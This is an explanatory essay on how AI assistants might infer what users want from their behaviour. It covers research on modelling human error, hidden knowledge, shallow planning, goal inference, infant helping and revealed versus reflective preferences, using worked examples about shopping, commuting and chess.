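### Copying the user or doing better than her

In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, the assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers the problem "wide open", which does not mean it has been proved unsolvable. Still, nobody has a general method, and the table is not enough by itself, for the reason given in the planner argument.

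An assistant that only has to match its user doesn't need to solve this problem. It can predict what she would do and do that, and designers can improve it by making its predictions more accurate. In the shopper's case, it would order both the midnight crisps and the rice flour.

An assistant that is supposed to do better than its user must sometimes choose differently from the user. Suppose the user buys crisps and flour, and the assistant should buy only the flour. Predicting both purchases perfectly does not show which one is the mistake, and training the assistant to predict more accurately only makes it better at reproducing that mistake. The assistant needs a model of the user's errors to tell the two apart, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

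Copying is more attractive when the assistant is less capable than the user, since it can get the flour right without understanding why the user bought it. But copying also limits the assistant to what she would have achieved herself. Christiano accepts that a simple model of human error is good enough for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company, and he expects a full model of people's mistakes to be about as hard to write as a full model of their behaviour.

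### Supplying the missing assumption

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that, to infer preferences, designers have to add what they call normative assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, because observation cannot provide them. One example is the noisy-choice rule that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes the contrary shopper.

A strong enough assumption about how people judge behaviour can make the problem solvable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes that people comparing two stretches of behaviour tend to prefer the one that falls less far short of the best available. It proves that the reward function is identifiable from their comparisons under this assumption, but the proof does not apply if people judge in some other way.

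Armstrong later called the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", arguing that people already share most of the assumptions an assistant needs. *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose to him. Critics had replied that watching her for longer would settle the matter, for example by showing how she responds when Bob flirts with her. Armstrong answers that this works only because the observer assumes she flirts and confides as other people do. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation as if it wanted the money, but nobody would recognise it as human.

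A commenter objected that the rules people use to read each other are as hidden as their preferences, so extracting them is no easier. Armstrong agreed, but thought both could be extracted because an observer can examine internal workings as well as behaviour. Two programs with identical outputs can work differently, and one may label as good an outcome that the other labels as bad. The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about internal workings is a way round it. For people, that evidence would depend on neuroscience, which the commenter doubted could identify anyone's internal models well enough within ten years.

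#### Learning the mistakes from data

Another hope is to learn people's biases instead of assuming in advance what they are. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed learning them from demonstrations across similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

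If the assistant knows what people want in some tasks, it can see what mistakes they make there and look for the same mistakes elsewhere. This assumes that it is right about those tasks and that the mistakes carry over. Alternatively, it can start from the noisy-choice rule and adjust it to fit a person's systematic errors, an approach that Mindermann and Armstrong call promising. This doesn't require a complete theory of human error, but it does assume that people are roughly rational.

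### Users who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that someone who is still learning can reveal more. In its example, one action produces an apple and another produces a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, it makes no difference which action the user chooses. A user who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing about her tastes, but a beginner who gets an apple and then repeats the action shows that she liked the apple.

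The same effect appeared in larger simulations, but only under some conditions. On a small grid with a hole and two rewards, the assistant inferred more from a learner than from an experienced user when both chose noisily, but less when both chose more reliably.

To infer what a learning user wants, the assistant has to know that she is learning. In the grid, the assistant began by giving each of the 25 candidate reward functions a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by a learning user, an assistant that treated her as experienced gave the true candidate barely more than 4%. An assistant that knew she was learning but was wrong about how usually did much better. Giles and Chan did not test their method on real people, and it still needs a normative assumption, because someone who dislikes apples and repeats whatever disappoints her would behave exactly like the beginner who enjoys them.

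*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) works out how much an observer can learn from two kinds of learner. One is a "no-regret" learner. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not taking the best action from the start, and she counts as no-regret if her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

An observer of a no-regret learner can find the learner's best action in each situation by copying what she did there last time, but in general can learn nothing more. If she buys oat milk every week, she may think all other milks are nearly as good or that they are undrinkable. Oat milk is her best choice either way, so an assistant can copy her as long as the shop has it. If the shop runs out, her past purchases aren't enough for the assistant to work out which substitute she would want.

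The other kind of learner gradually settles into the noisy-choice rule, and her mistakes fill in the rest of the ranking. If the assistant knows λ, it can turn the shares of her choices into differences in utility:

u(a) − u(b) = (1/λ) × ln(share of a / share of b)

Suppose the user buys oat milk 70% of the time, soy 20% and almond 10%. At λ = 1, oat's estimated value is 1.25 above soy's, and soy's is 0.69 above almond's, so the assistant should substitute soy when oat is unavailable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on this method's error. If the user learns fast enough, the bound implies that the average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate.

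The result depends on her slips following the rule. If she buys almond milk only when her sister visits, its 10% share is little evidence of how much she likes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the rule describes limited human reasoning poorly, because following it perfectly requires knowing the exact value of every option.

### Borrowing people's assumptions from language models

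The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the impossibility result matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suggest that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a chess game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong replies in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that he himself sometimes tried to lose to his young daughter and failed, because he could not get her to see the winning move. An observer needs to know about the daughter, and about what parents are like, to interpret his moves correctly.

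Language models have learned much of this background. Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and GPT-3's answer was that he definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was his young daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Books and conversations contain many judgements about people's motives, so a model can learn the assumptions from text. This is consistent with the theorem, because those judgements are the extra information that an observer needs.

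A few sensible answers from GPT-3 are only anecdotal evidence, and Armstrong adds that a model must also use words like "flourishing" as people do, including in situations nobody has described. People's shared assumptions may also be wrong. People overrate each other's rationality, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested did the same. An assistant that learns its model of human error from text may therefore also learn to read too much intention into a mistake.

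Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are because writers and editors remove errors in reasoning before a text reaches the training data. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys in the same gambles, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices than its predictions for people had been. This suggests that the error comes at least partly from the model's assumptions about people. The tests used gambles and abstract choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks, so they don't show how models interpret someone's shopping or messages.

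The evidence on later models is indirect. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict the participants' choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the participants made, though o1-mini came closer. Predicting too much caution is a different error from predicting that people will maximise their average winnings, since a cautious person gives up some average winnings for safety. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some newer models' choices tracked expected value more consistently than people's did. But it tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses this way could still predict that people will choose erratically.

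### How wrong can the error model be?

No error model will match a real person exactly, so it matters how much a small fault in the model distorts the inferred preferences. Some faults are harmless given unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under this assumption an assistant using the noisy-choice rule with the wrong λ still infers the right ranking. The rule depends only on λ multiplied by utility, so an assistant whose λ is twice the true value infers utilities half their true size, which leaves the ranking unchanged. After only two or three flight bookings, however, too high a λ still makes an assistant too confident about what the user prefers.

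They also show that the noisy-choice rule finds the user's best course of action under many other patterns of mistakes, as long as she takes the best action more often than any other. This condition fails if she buys the midnight crisps on most nights against her better judgement. A model that assumes she makes no mistakes is not robust to any mistakes she does make.

Hong and colleagues studied small errors of any kind in the assistant's model of the user. They first considered choices on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. They proved that for any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the assistant assumes but whose reward function is very far from the one it infers. The proof constructs this person by placing tiny biases on exactly the actions the assistant saw, and Hong and colleagues doubt that anyone like her exists.

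Their more encouraging theorem excludes such cases with a smoothness condition. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further never makes them choose vanilla more often. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model, so improving the human model lowers this bound.

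Experiments supported this. In one, ten people played a game about landing a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model closer to how these people played, the inferred goal became more accurate. But the assistant had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, which is much easier than inferring what someone wants from a weekly shop.

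Large faults in the assistant's model of the user do serious damage even in simple simulations. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared an assistant that knows what kind of irrationality a user has with one that always assumes noisy choice. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted user heads for a small nearby reward because she cannot see a larger, more distant one. An assistant that assumes she saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one.

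Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They object that the hopeful theorem assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to how it measures error, because two sets of very small utilities can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. Their own measure compares rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, no standard noisy model guarantees a small error, however slightly the behaviour differs from the model's predictions.

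That result is less alarming than it sounds. A user who is almost indifferent between two yoghurts might pick one of them 50.1% of the time. A tiny change in her behaviour would then reverse the inferred ranking. This counts as the largest possible error, but getting the wrong yoghurt would hardly bother her.

The result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose the assistant assumes that its user values a benefit one week away at 0.91 of its value today, when the true figure is 0.90. A reward function that fits her choices could include 910 points for filling the freezer and −1,000 points for emptying it a week later. At 0.91, the penalty is worth −910 today, so the two rewards cancel and don't affect the behaviour the assistant expects. At 0.90, the penalty is worth −900, so filling the freezer earns a net 10 points. If her real likes and dislikes are worth a point or two each, an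 assistant that planned with the true figure and these rewards would fill her freezer every week. If both rewards were larger, an even smaller error would cause the same problem.

Skalse and Abate prove that such reward functions always exist, but they do not prove that an assistant would choose one. A method that favoured small, plain rewards would probably avoid the freezer entries. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates in a way like this could help, but the designer would have to be sure that the remaining candidates included the true reward function, and behaviour cannot confirm that.

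The same theorem holds when the assistant is slightly wrong about what the user's actions lead to. An assistant that did not know about Saturday's guest would make this error about the rice flour, even with a perfect model of how its user makes mistakes.

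## What goes wrong when the user knows or plans more than the assistant?

If a user buys a bag of rice flour for Saturday's guest, an assistant that doesn't know about the guest will misread that one purchase. If a reason the assistant doesn't know about affects a choice the user makes every day, the assistant can become almost certain of something false.

### Hidden knowledge

Suppose a navigation assistant is learning what a driver wants from her commute. The motorway is fast, while the coast road is slow but has sea views. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that she likes scenery and 0.9 that she wants speed. It assumes that a driver who likes scenery takes the coast road 90% of the time, and that one who wants speed takes it 5% of the time. One morning she takes the coast road. The assistant's belief in "likes scenery" becomes

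0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

After three such mornings it is above 0.99. In fact she finds the coast road tedious, and is taking it because she heard on the radio that the motorway is closed for roadworks.

The assistant's arithmetic is right, but its 5% estimate for a speed-seeker taking the coast road is badly wrong while the motorway is closed. It could instead allow a 0.2 chance that she knows of a closure, and assume that a driver who wants speed and knows of a closure takes the coast road 95% of the time. The overall chance that a speed-seeker takes the coast road is now 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, so her first trip raises the probability that she likes scenery only to 0.30. The most likely explanation, at 0.58, is that she wants speed and knows of a closure.

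What the assistant should conclude from later mornings depends on how long it thinks closures last. The table gives its belief in "likes scenery".

| Mornings on the coast road | Ignores closures | Allows for one closure lasting all week | Treats each morning as a fresh 0.2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

If one closure can last all week, three mornings give the assistant hardly more evidence about what she likes than one, because a single closure it doesn't know about could explain all three trips. An assistant that treats each morning separately would need three separate closures to explain the same trips, which is unlikely, so it ends up fairly sure that she likes the view.

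The assistant can also allow too much for hidden knowledge. If it gave a 0.9 chance that she knows of a closure, her first trip would leave "likes scenery" at its starting value of 0.10, and it would learn nothing from her driving. It can't work out which figure to use from her trips alone, because the same route could reflect a liking for scenery or knowledge of a closure. It could find out by checking a traffic report or asking her.

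### Copying a better-informed user

Copying the user gets the flour right, but only because she has already chosen it. Copying works less well when the assistant has to make a new choice without knowing a fact she would have used. Researchers who train programs to imitate experts call such facts privileged information.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a program that copies a better-informed teacher learns to take each action as often as the teacher took it across all the situations that look the same to the program. Suppose the motorway is closed on 20% of mornings, and a self-driving car that can't tell when it is closed learns to copy the driver. The car will take the coast road on a random 23% of mornings, so it will head for the closed motorway on 77% of the mornings with a closure.

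Averaging can leave the student worse off than it would be without a teacher. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, a player chooses among four doors. One opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two lose the player 2, and only the teacher knows which one has the reward. The teacher always opens that door, so a student that copies the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses 0.67 on average. A student that ignored the teacher and worked out the code would get 1 every time.

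Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn by trial and error everywhere else. This did better than imitation alone, trial and error alone, or fixed mixtures of the two. But trial and error needs a score for each attempt, which an assistant doesn't have while it is still working out what its user wants. *RAIL* (2026) instead trains the teacher to act in ways that a student with less information can follow. The student then fully matched its teacher in two test environments and came within 0.01 in a third. This is a sensible way to train robots in simulation, but a human user would have to limit her choices to ones her assistant could understand.

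Sometimes the assistant can work out the hidden fact from what happens next. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a task with five buttons in which only the expert knows the right one. The learner gets noisy feedback after each press, so it could eventually find the right button. But in some versions of the task, a learner trained only on recordings of the expert pressed one random button repeatedly and was right only one time in five after 2,000 steps.

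In the recordings, the expert had made every press, so the learner came to treat a press as good evidence of which button is right. It kept doing so when the presses were its own. Learners that practised by acting did not have this problem, and they matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. A shopping assistant could make the same mistake if it adds wheat flour by default, the user doesn't notice, and it then reads the order history as a record of her choices. It would become more and more confident that she likes wheat flour.

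This kind of recovery works only if the hidden fact stays the same for long enough and leaves traces. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for whether a learner can imitate an expert who perceives different things, but to apply it someone has to draw a diagram of what causes what. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that imitation can fail catastrophically if hidden facts affect the reward and are more or less common when the learner acts than when the expert was recorded. For example, a car that learned from a month of driving through roadworks could fail this way once the motorway reopened.

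### Missing features

The navigation assistant could represent a closed road, even if it didn't know about one, but some assistants can't represent something their user cares about. For example, a shopper may choose eggs by price, taste and how the hens live, while the assistant's data includes nothing about the hens.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much this can matter. They assume that the user's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A matrix A turns the full list of features into what the learner perceives. They define the teaching risk as

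ρ = the largest value of w · v, over every v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Here v is a change in the features that the learner can't perceive. The teaching risk is therefore the most that such a change of size 1 can matter to the user. It is 0 if she cares only about things the learner can perceive, and 1 if she cares only about things it can't.

When the assistant's only limitation is that it can't perceive some features, the teaching risk ρ is the square root of the sum of the missing features' squared weights. Suppose the shopper's weights are 2/3 for low price, 2/3 for taste and 1/3 for the hens' welfare. An assistant that can't perceive welfare has a teaching risk of 0.33, and one that can perceive only price has a risk of 0.75.

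If the learner perfectly matches the teacher's behaviour on the features it perceives, the gap between their true scores is at most the teaching risk ρ times the distance between their results, measured on all the features. A small teaching risk therefore guarantees that the learner scores close to the teacher, but if the risk is large, the learner may score much worse.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the bad case with a row of five squares worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square, which is worth nothing, so its teaching risk is 1. The teacher walks right and steps back and forth between the two best squares. A learner that walked left and stepped back and forth between the two worst would think it was copying the teacher perfectly. The teacher would do better to demonstrate a worse path, stepping back and forth between the middle square and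 the one to its right. The learner could then confuse that path only with the one between the middle square and the square to its left, which does less harm.

They also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the user's best behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner, whatever weights the learner puts on the features it perceives. The assistant would then find fault with its user for doing the right thing. The proof assumes that the range of achievable results has no sharp corners, an assumption that fails when there are only a few options. For example, if the shop sells two kinds of eggs and the ones from better-kept hens are also cheaper, an assistant that perceives only price will agree with her choice. They also prove a limit on how bad her behaviour can look when the risk is small.

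In simulated grids with 100 features, learners' results varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many did well even at fairly high risk, so the guarantee is pessimistic. Learners did well more easily when future rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones, because a learner that knew of only one good square, however distant, could still go there and collect the reward.

The user can lower the risk by telling the assistant what it is missing. Haug and colleagues tested a teacher that gives the learner one feature at a time, always the one that reduces the risk most. This worked much better than adding features at random. In small grids with a few prizes and obstacles, the teacher usually started with a prize or an obstacle. But the teacher has to know exactly what the learner perceives, and few shoppers know which facts their assistant is missing. An assistant that still lacks features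 may do better to obey the user than to follow its own estimate of what the user wants.

### Shallow planning

Even an assistant that perceives everything can misread a plan that extends further ahead than it can look. Suppose it watches a chess player give up her queen to force checkmate three moves later. An assistant that could see the checkmate would expect the sacrifice, but one that looks only one move ahead sees just the loss of a queen, which players usually value at nine pawns. If it applies the noisy-choice rule with λ = 1 and utility measured in pawns, it expects a normal player to choose the sacrifice over a quiet move about once in 8,100 times. Suppose it initially assigned a probability of 0.001 to her disliking her queen as much as others value theirs. After the sacrifice, that probability rises to 0.89.

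The whole chicken bought for three meals posed the same problem, which was solved by counting more days. In general, though, the assistant doesn't know how far ahead its user is thinking. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both how far ahead someone is thinking and what their goal is from their behaviour. They describe someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding a route to the orange star takes more search, even though the route is no longer than before. The noisy-choice rule can't explain the switch, because it makes mistakes depend on an option's value, not on how hard the option is to find. An observer who understood the switch could help with a single hint about which way to turn.

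The method uses a search program that improves its answer step by step. The observer records what the program would choose after one step, two steps and so on, then finds the combination of goal and stopping point that best explains the person's actions. This takes little extra computation because a long search includes all the shorter ones.

In a simulated maze with five exits, the method predicted the next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a noisy-choice model. It also recovered almost exactly how far ahead each of five simulated agents looked. These results are a best case, because the agents planned exactly as the method assumes. Even so, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which means the method was still partly wrong about what the agents wanted even though it accurately inferred how well they planned.

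They applied the same idea to human chess games, assuming that players wanted to win and inferring only how they planned. Their method predicted moves with 44.17% accuracy, compared with 42.06% for a network that doesn't search. Most of that gain came from adding search, since using the same search length for everybody reached 43.64%. The inferred search lengths do look meaningful, since they were greater for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move.

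In a third test, one person described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The inferred budget was how many rounds of "what will the listener think I mean?" the speaker went through. Speakers in the weakest pairs seemed to describe colours literally, while those in stronger pairs sometimes took the listener's view into account. Knowing the budget hardly improved the predictions, which were already right about 84% of the time.

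With this method, the assistant has to search ten steps ahead itself to discover that a user plans that far. Computers can do this in chess because they search deeper than people do. But a weaker assistant, such as one that plans one meal at a time, can't identify a user who plans meals for the week.

An assistant can get around this by learning from other people's games. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a model that learned from games played on the website Lichess between 2023 and 2025 to predict the moves of human players at every level, including their mistakes. Such a model can predict a sacrifice if strong players have made similar ones before. *Matilda* (2026) ranks Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, and cites a related system that adapts to an individual after about 20 games. Maia-3's predecessor, Maia-2, sorts players into 11 rating categories and,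 according to *Playing Dumb* (2026), was built to match play at a selected level. Maia-3 may also do something like planning at different depths. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that a higher skill setting draws on later layers of the network, and compares this to how people plan further ahead as they gain expertise.

These models predict what a player will do and assume that she wants to win. They also depend on a huge public record of other people playing the same game. When a user has an unusual plan for her week's meals, there is no such record from her or anyone else.

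People make a similar error when someone else's plan is too complicated for them. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) gives the example of a robot that collects parts to build a key for either an orange or a green door. The robot's path would be a detour if it wanted the orange key, so an observer who checked every route would infer that it wants the green one. People often answer orange because they don't notice the shorter route to the orange parts.

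Nakahashi and Yamada asked 47 people to judge an agent's goal in nine such puzzles. A model that favours easily predicted plans correlated at 0.92 with the participants' average ratings, while one that weighs every plan correlated at 0.77. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the puzzles to make the two models disagree, so the difference is probably smaller in everyday life. The result still suggests that a weaker assistant will often find a wrong explanation that seems to fit, because it compares the user's actions only with the plans it can think of.

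### Judging by outcomes

Nobody can predict every move of a much stronger chess player, because anyone who could would play just as well. But anyone can easily predict that the stronger player will win. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* describes this combination of being less sure of the actions and more sure of their outcome.

The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but it expects very different results. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the observer could see, so the observer should expect Deep Blue to do even better than it had forecast. The same move by RandomBlue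 is probably a blunder.

An assistant that treats its driver like RandomBlue will assume she took the coast road on a whim, while one that treats her like Deep Blue will consider what she might know about the roads. The second assistant can learn about the motorway from a choice it could not have made itself. With the figures used earlier, her first trip along the coast raises the probability that she knows of a closure from 0.2 to 0.64, provided that drivers who like scenery take that road equally often whether or not they know of a closure.

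Outcomes can also reveal goals that aren't clear from single actions. Arbital suggests that if the results of someone's past actions have a short description, that description may be the goal. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on some days, the coast road on others and once the train, but is at her desk by nine every morning. Or suppose a chess player gives up her queen in three games out of 20 and wins 18. The assistant can infer that the driver wants to be on time and the player wants to win, even if it doesn't understand any of their choices.

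A surprising move suggests a deeper plan only if the user is good at what she is doing. A beginner who loses her queen in chess has usually made a mistake. The domain must also be complicated enough for the user to see something that the assistant can't. In noughts and crosses, where the best play is well known, a surprising move is simply a mistake.

Even with a skilled user, the same results can serve several goals. According to Arbital, an observer may be surer of someone's strategy than of her goal. A user who saves a third of her salary may want to buy a house or to leave her job. Regular side effects can also look like goals, as when the driver burns petrol every morning. The assistant also has to be able to see the outcome. The rice flour kept a guest from falling ill, which no order history records. If the user makes a decision only once, the assistant has no earlier outcomes to go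 by.

### Goals behind failed plans

When a user's plan fails, the outcome is a poor guide to the goal. For example, someone who locks herself out of the house did not want to end up outside. To infer the goal, the assistant has to recognise the plan.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) does this by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Its simulated person has a goal and searches for a route to it, slightly randomly, until she reaches a limit on how much she can think, which varies from one plan to the next. She then takes the route to the most promising place she found and plans again from there. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It drops guesses that don't fit what she does next, and extends the others only when she reaches the end of their plans.

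One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test domains is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. A short-sighted player might use her only key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second. Under the usual noisy-choice model, this move is unlikely if she wants the gem behind both doors, because it puts that gem permanently out of reach. Under their model, a player who wants that gem can make this move because she hasn't planned far enough ahead.

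In a pilot study with eight people and ten such paths, their model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-choice model. Their model also needed less computation, since the observer never works out a complete plan for every goal. In the gem maze it took under a second per step on average, against 154 seconds for the standard method, a difference that matters for an assistant that runs on a phone.

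The most relevant tests for a weaker assistant are those in which the player planned better than the observer assumed. In one version, the observer assumed that players judged distances in a straight line through the walls, but they actually knew the true distances along the corridors. After three quarters of the path, it picked the right gem 90% of the time, compared with 73% when its assumption was correct. With players who planned perfectly, the figure was 80%. In a second domain, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, the observer did slightly worse with perfect planners than with the kind it expected, at 80% against 87%. An observer that underestimates someone's planning can still identify their goal, at least when choosing from three gems or five words.

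The observer did about as well with real players. Five people each played 30 times in both domains, and it identified their goals 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

#### Three kinds of mistake

A later study by largely the same group, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), separates mistakes in goals, plans and actions. In its model, a person may briefly have the wrong version of a goal in mind, may not plan far enough ahead, or may do something she didn't intend, like dropping a block.

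Alanqary and colleagues showed people animated paths, pausing the animation to ask what the agent was trying to do. People's average answers correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 for the lettered blocks (27 people). In one maze, the agent wasted a key on the first door to the red gem. People recognised at once that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The noisy-choice model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

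In another example, the agent stacked blocks to spell "paer". People took this for a misspelling of "pear", but the noisy-choice model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The richer model did slightly worse than simpler ones on paths where the only mistakes were stray actions, and the noisy-choice model worked well when the agent corrected its planning mistakes within a move or two.

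People could infer the goal despite a mistake, even if they didn't notice the mistake. When there was a mistake, 81% of those asked about the maze and 70% of those asked about the blocks said there was one, but people correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

The correlations measure how closely the model's judgments match people's, and Alanqary and colleagues tuned its settings to maximise that match. They do not show how often the model or people would be right about a real person. The model also assumes that the observer and the agent share the same picture of the world. That is true in the maze, where everyone can see every door and key, but not on the coast road. An assistant using this model could make sense of a driver who forgot her keys, but it would still misread one who knew about the roadworks.

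### Helping at 18 months

Toddlers know less, plan less well and can do less than adults, but they can sometimes tell what an adult is trying to do. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met ran into trouble. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines.

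Each situation had a control version with nearly the same movements but no problem. For example, the man threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped into the doors while lifting the magazines on top of the cabinet. The controls were meant to rule out that toddlers simply like picking things up or opening doors. Every child saw five situations with a problem and five without, so 12 children saw each version.

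In six of the ten situations, the children helped significantly more often when there was a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. Of the helpful acts, 84% came in the first ten seconds, while the man was looking only at the object. After that he began glancing at the child as well, and after 20 seconds he named the problem aloud. The children got no reward or praise.

*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru showed similar helping behaviour, though the overall rate varied between cultures. They helped little or not at all in the control versions.

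In one situation the child knew more than the man. A spoon had fallen through a hole into a box, and the man tried to reach it through the hole because he didn't know about a flap on the side. Children opened the flap and got the spoon out, but not if he had thrown it in deliberately. To help, they had to recognize that he had a sensible goal but was going about it the wrong way.

Warneken and Tomasello also gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people. The chimpanzees reliably fetched things that a person couldn't reach but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. An outstretched arm makes the goal easy to infer, which may be why the children also helped most in those tasks.

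All these goals were physical and quick to achieve, and a child who handed back the marker by mistake would have done no harm. The children could also see what the man's problem was, such as when he stretched for the marker and failed to reach it, whereas a shopping assistant that sees only the finished order has no record of what its user was trying to get.

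## How do revealed preferences differ from reflective ones?

When a user orders crisps at midnight, her assistant can easily infer what she wants, but less easily whether she would endorse wanting it on reflection. Philosophers and economists have several competing accounts of which wants are truly a person's own, and whether her desire for crisps qualifies depends on the account.

The verdicts depend on details, so suppose she adds the crisps after late shifts, when she is tired and hungry. On Sunday afternoons, when she plans the week's shop, she leaves them off. She knows they are bad for her, and she has told the assistant she wants to eat better.

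### Choice as the only evidence

In the revealed-preference tradition that began with Samuelson, a person's choices are the only evidence of what she wants. Other people can observe her choices but not her wishes. Relying on choices also restrains observers who would overrule her with their own views of what she should want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that this approach is practical for AI because the system has access to data on choices. If a user buys crisps but says she wants to eat better, an assistant that followed this rule would buy the crisps and ignore what she said.

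Amartya Sen attacked this tradition in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that economists give a person a single ranking and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that someone who has no use for these distinctions may choose consistently but "must be a bit of a fool". For example, a shopper may buy a coffee she likes less because its growers earn more. Sen called this commitment, and an assistant that saw only her purchases would conclude that she likes the taste. He proposed letting people rank their own rankings, as *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains. A user could then act on one ranking at midnight but still rank the one she holds on Sunday above it.

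In 1993 Sen added the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple if the bowl holds two but takes nothing if it holds only one, because he doesn't want to take the last. He appears to prefer an apple to no apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. An economist can make his choices consistent by treating "the last apple" as a different option, but has to know about manners to do so. Similarly, crisps after a late shift may be a different good from crisps on a quiet Sunday, and the user's order history doesn't show whether they are.

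### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person's own will depends on her attitude to her desires. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as eat crisps, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrated the difference between second-order desires and volitions with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but does not want to take the drug.

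Frankfurt also compared addicts who take the same drug. An unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire, while a willing addict is glad to have the craving. They may behave identically, but only the willing addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. By this test, the user's desire for crisps is a craving if she wishes she would not act on it. If she has no view either way, the assistant can't use this test to infer what she really wants.

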